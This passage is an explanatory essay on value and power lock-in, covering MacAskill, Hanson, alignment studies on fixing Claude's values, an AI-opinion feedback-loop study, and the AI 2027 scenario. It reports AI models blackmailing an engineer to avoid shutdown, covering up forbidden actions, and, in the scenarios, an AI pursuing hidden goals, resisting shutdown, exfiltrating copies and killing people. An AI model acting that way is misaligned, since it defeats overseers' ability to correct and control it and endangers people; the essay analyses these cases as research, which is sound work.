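- People could alter their own minds so that no evidence would ever change certain beliefs.

Other developments would remove the usual causes of upheaval. Once people had invented nearly everything they could, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A single dominant power would have no rivals. If several powers remained but defending had become much easier than attacking, each could keep what it had. MacAskill thinks star systems could be this easy to defend, in which case the first division of space might last.

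None of this technology has to exist at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are likely to hold power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the American founders may turn out to have achieved it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on their ideas. But as with the Paris traffic rule, that result would depend on later victories that the founders could not foresee.

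To lock in their power permanently, leaders must keep removing risks faster than new ones appear. Planning further ahead each time is not enough. If they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in every period, they have a 35 percent chance of keeping it for ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and are certain to lose it eventually. If the risk also halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5 and so on, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

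MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. If the future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, reducing the variance by a third would be like learning enough to move the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction. That would be a large change for one century, but much would remain uncertain. The figure is MacAskill's personal judgement, not a calculated result. Uncertainty can also fall without any single decision causing it, just as Arthur's market locks in through hundreds of small purchases.

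### Can anyone fix an AI system's values?

It is easy to keep exact copies of today's AI models, but much harder to give a model chosen values that also guide it in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

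Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best training on test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

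Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The most relevant result for lock-in is that these improvements survived a further stage of training. But the researchers had chosen that stage to encourage harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the values would survive training that rewarded something else.

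In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to correct ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are good evidence that developers can correct a fault they already know how to measure. An institution meant to last a million years would also have to handle faults that nobody had thought to test for.

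Other evidence is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their motives are becoming more difficult to check by reading what they write. Finnveden and colleagues' plan depends on that kind of checking, though they expect better tools for looking inside models.

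Developers also aren't trying to keep values constant yet. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) found that the values Claude expresses vary between models. Anthropic trains each model's character slightly differently. *Claude's Constitution*, also from Anthropic, warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

By late 2026, developers could influence a model's values but could not reliably fix them. But Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's companies, because it could use AI no more capable than people, test it for as long as it liked, and forbid competing systems. They also warn that failing to control AI would probably not keep the future open, because AI systems with unintended goals might take over. Those systems would then have to solve the same problem to keep their goals stable in their successors.

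### Does using AI entrench beliefs?

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop in which an AI model learns opinions from people and repeats them to people, who then become more confident in them. The next version of the model learns from those more confident people.

In one mathematical model, people estimate a quantity from noisy measurements, and an AI combines their opinions and reports the result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. Whether the error grows depends on the number of users multiplied by how much the AI trusts each user and by how much each user trusts the AI, where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's opinion as much weight as one's own. If the product is above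 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer, however many new measurements people make.

With 100 users, this happens if each kind of trust is just over 0.1. That threshold is low because of an assumption that the weight the AI gives each user doesn't shrink as users are added. If the AI instead divided a total weight of 1 equally among the 100 users, the error would grow only if they trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

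They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents discussed opinions from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each agent repeatedly consulted an "authority" that drew its views from the agents. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. But the same small language model played all the agents and the authority, and its instructions specified how much the agents should trust the authority. Real people would probably have agreed less readily.

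Finally, Qiu and colleagues examined how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They expected that if the feedback loop existed, variety would start falling faster when a new version replaced an old one.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Variety over the whole period | Fell for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5 |
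| Change in trend when a new version arrived | Downward at all three changes on the main measure, with mixed results on some others |
| The same test on the most active 1 percent of users | Downward on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two |

Qiu and colleagues call these results early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. People's messages may have covered a narrower range of ideas because they found new uses for the chatbot, not because their beliefs narrowed. The study also did not test whether the variety would recover if the chatbot changed or people stopped using it. It is therefore weak evidence for a self-reinforcing mechanism and not yet evidence of lock-in.

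### Would competition prevent lock-in?

The economist Robin Hanson disputes MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that living forever doesn't give anyone stable values or control of the world. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change greatly. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". Many immortal beings could also keep competing with each other, as biologists once thought bacteria did.

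Hanson thinks lock-in of the kind MacAskill fears would require one power to take over the world, and doubts that any AI system will improve fast enough to do so. Even a power that ruled Earth would probably meet competing alien civilisations in about a billion years. Hanson is more worried by MacAskill's remedy, which includes limits on competition between countries while humanity reflects on its values. An authority strong enough to impose those limits might cause the lock-in MacAskill wants to avoid.

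Finnveden and colleagues, writing two months after Hanson, partly answer the point about changing values. Competition changes a society's values when some values help their holders win. But if AI systems were equally good at trade, war and research whatever their final goals, and every group could use them, a group's values would matter much less to its success.

MacAskill also replies that a country with a small lead might turn it into dominance if AI improved itself quickly enough. If no country became dominant, he adds, strong defences could still preserve the existing powers, and AI systems could enforce treaties between them.

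Hanson is right that immortality is not enough, and the replies don't fully answer his point about rot. Finnveden and colleagues' most reliable protections against changing values are resetting AI systems often, avoiding unsettling questions and, if necessary, stopping technological progress. A country with serious rivals could not do these things for long without being overtaken. Strong defences would help only if they stayed strong as rivals' technology improved. Lock-in without a single dominant power is therefore possible, but it needs either very durable defences or a treaty that every major power can verify. AI-run research has not yet given any company a decisive lead.

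### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story whose two endings depend on one vote. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has 20 percent of the world's computing power, and its Chinese rival DeepCent has 10 percent and is two months behind. In September 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, which make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Agent-4 has goals of its own and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. A small committee then has to vote on whether to keep using it.

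In TBPN Digest's summary, *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon if the committee continues the race. If the committee slows down, the US government pools computing power, outside researchers join the work, and the company returns to AI designs whose reasoning people can read. The resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials.

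In an introduction to later work by the same team, Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The vote therefore decides who ends up in control more than whether that control becomes permanent. The table compares the vote with the six conditions for a single decision to have lasting consequences.

| Condition | In the story | Argued or assumed? |
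|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes attainable | The committee could vote either way | Mostly assumed. Two written endings do not show that both were likely. |
| A small group chose, and others would have chosen differently | A few company leaders and officials decide | Partly argued, through OpenBrain's lead. The story assumes that no other company makes the choice irrelevant. |
| Self-reinforcing mechanism | AI speeds up AI research and designs its own successor | Argued in the most detail |
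| Cost of leaving outgrew the gain | A pause could let China take the lead | The cost is argued, but the gain from stopping a dangerous AI also grows |
| Nobody could reverse it | Either the AI or the committee becomes too powerful to stop | Assumed from how capable the AI becomes |
| Effect outlasted the choice | People are extinct, or the committee controls a superintelligence | Certain for extinction, but assumed for the committee |

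The story also makes the vote look more powerful than it would be. To reach the slowdown ending, the government has to gain control of the computing power, the company has to make its AI readable again, and researchers have to align the new system. The United States then has to reach a deal while China has a misaligned superintelligence. Even if each step is likely, the ending could still be improbable, as with the steps that followed the Paris traffic rule. The vote could be that year's most important decision, but its effect could be much smaller than the difference between the endings.

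*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up scenario that a researcher wrote with the *AI 2027* team's help, changes two assumptions. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. The president orders the company to shut it down, but by then Agent-4 has deliberately let Chinese hackers steal a copy, and it later sends more copies to computers around the world. The order comes too late to settle the outcome, so the effect of a decision like the committee's depends heavily on whether the AI can escape first. Rivalry doesn't prevent lock-in in this scenario either. According to one reader's summary, it ends with a new superintelligence enforcing a treaty that limits how much of space each AI may use, much like the treaties MacAskill describes.

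According to the follow-up, 2027 was the most likely single year in the team's forecast, but the median was later. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that Kokotajlo afterwards wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the story. The team also moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding beyond 2027. This revision predates the faster progress that METR measured in November 2026, so it may already be out of date. A later date would not weaken the argument about the vote much, since the argument depends more on how quickly AI improves once it can do its own research.

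In 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depicts the outcome it prefers. In this scenario, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Rodriguez and Cox stress that the plan tries to keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would advance slowly together, and Kokotajlo wants them to be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would make it harder for a single committee vote to settle the matter. But the agreement would need inspectors with the power to stop any company or country from racing ahead, and Hanson warned about an authority with that power.
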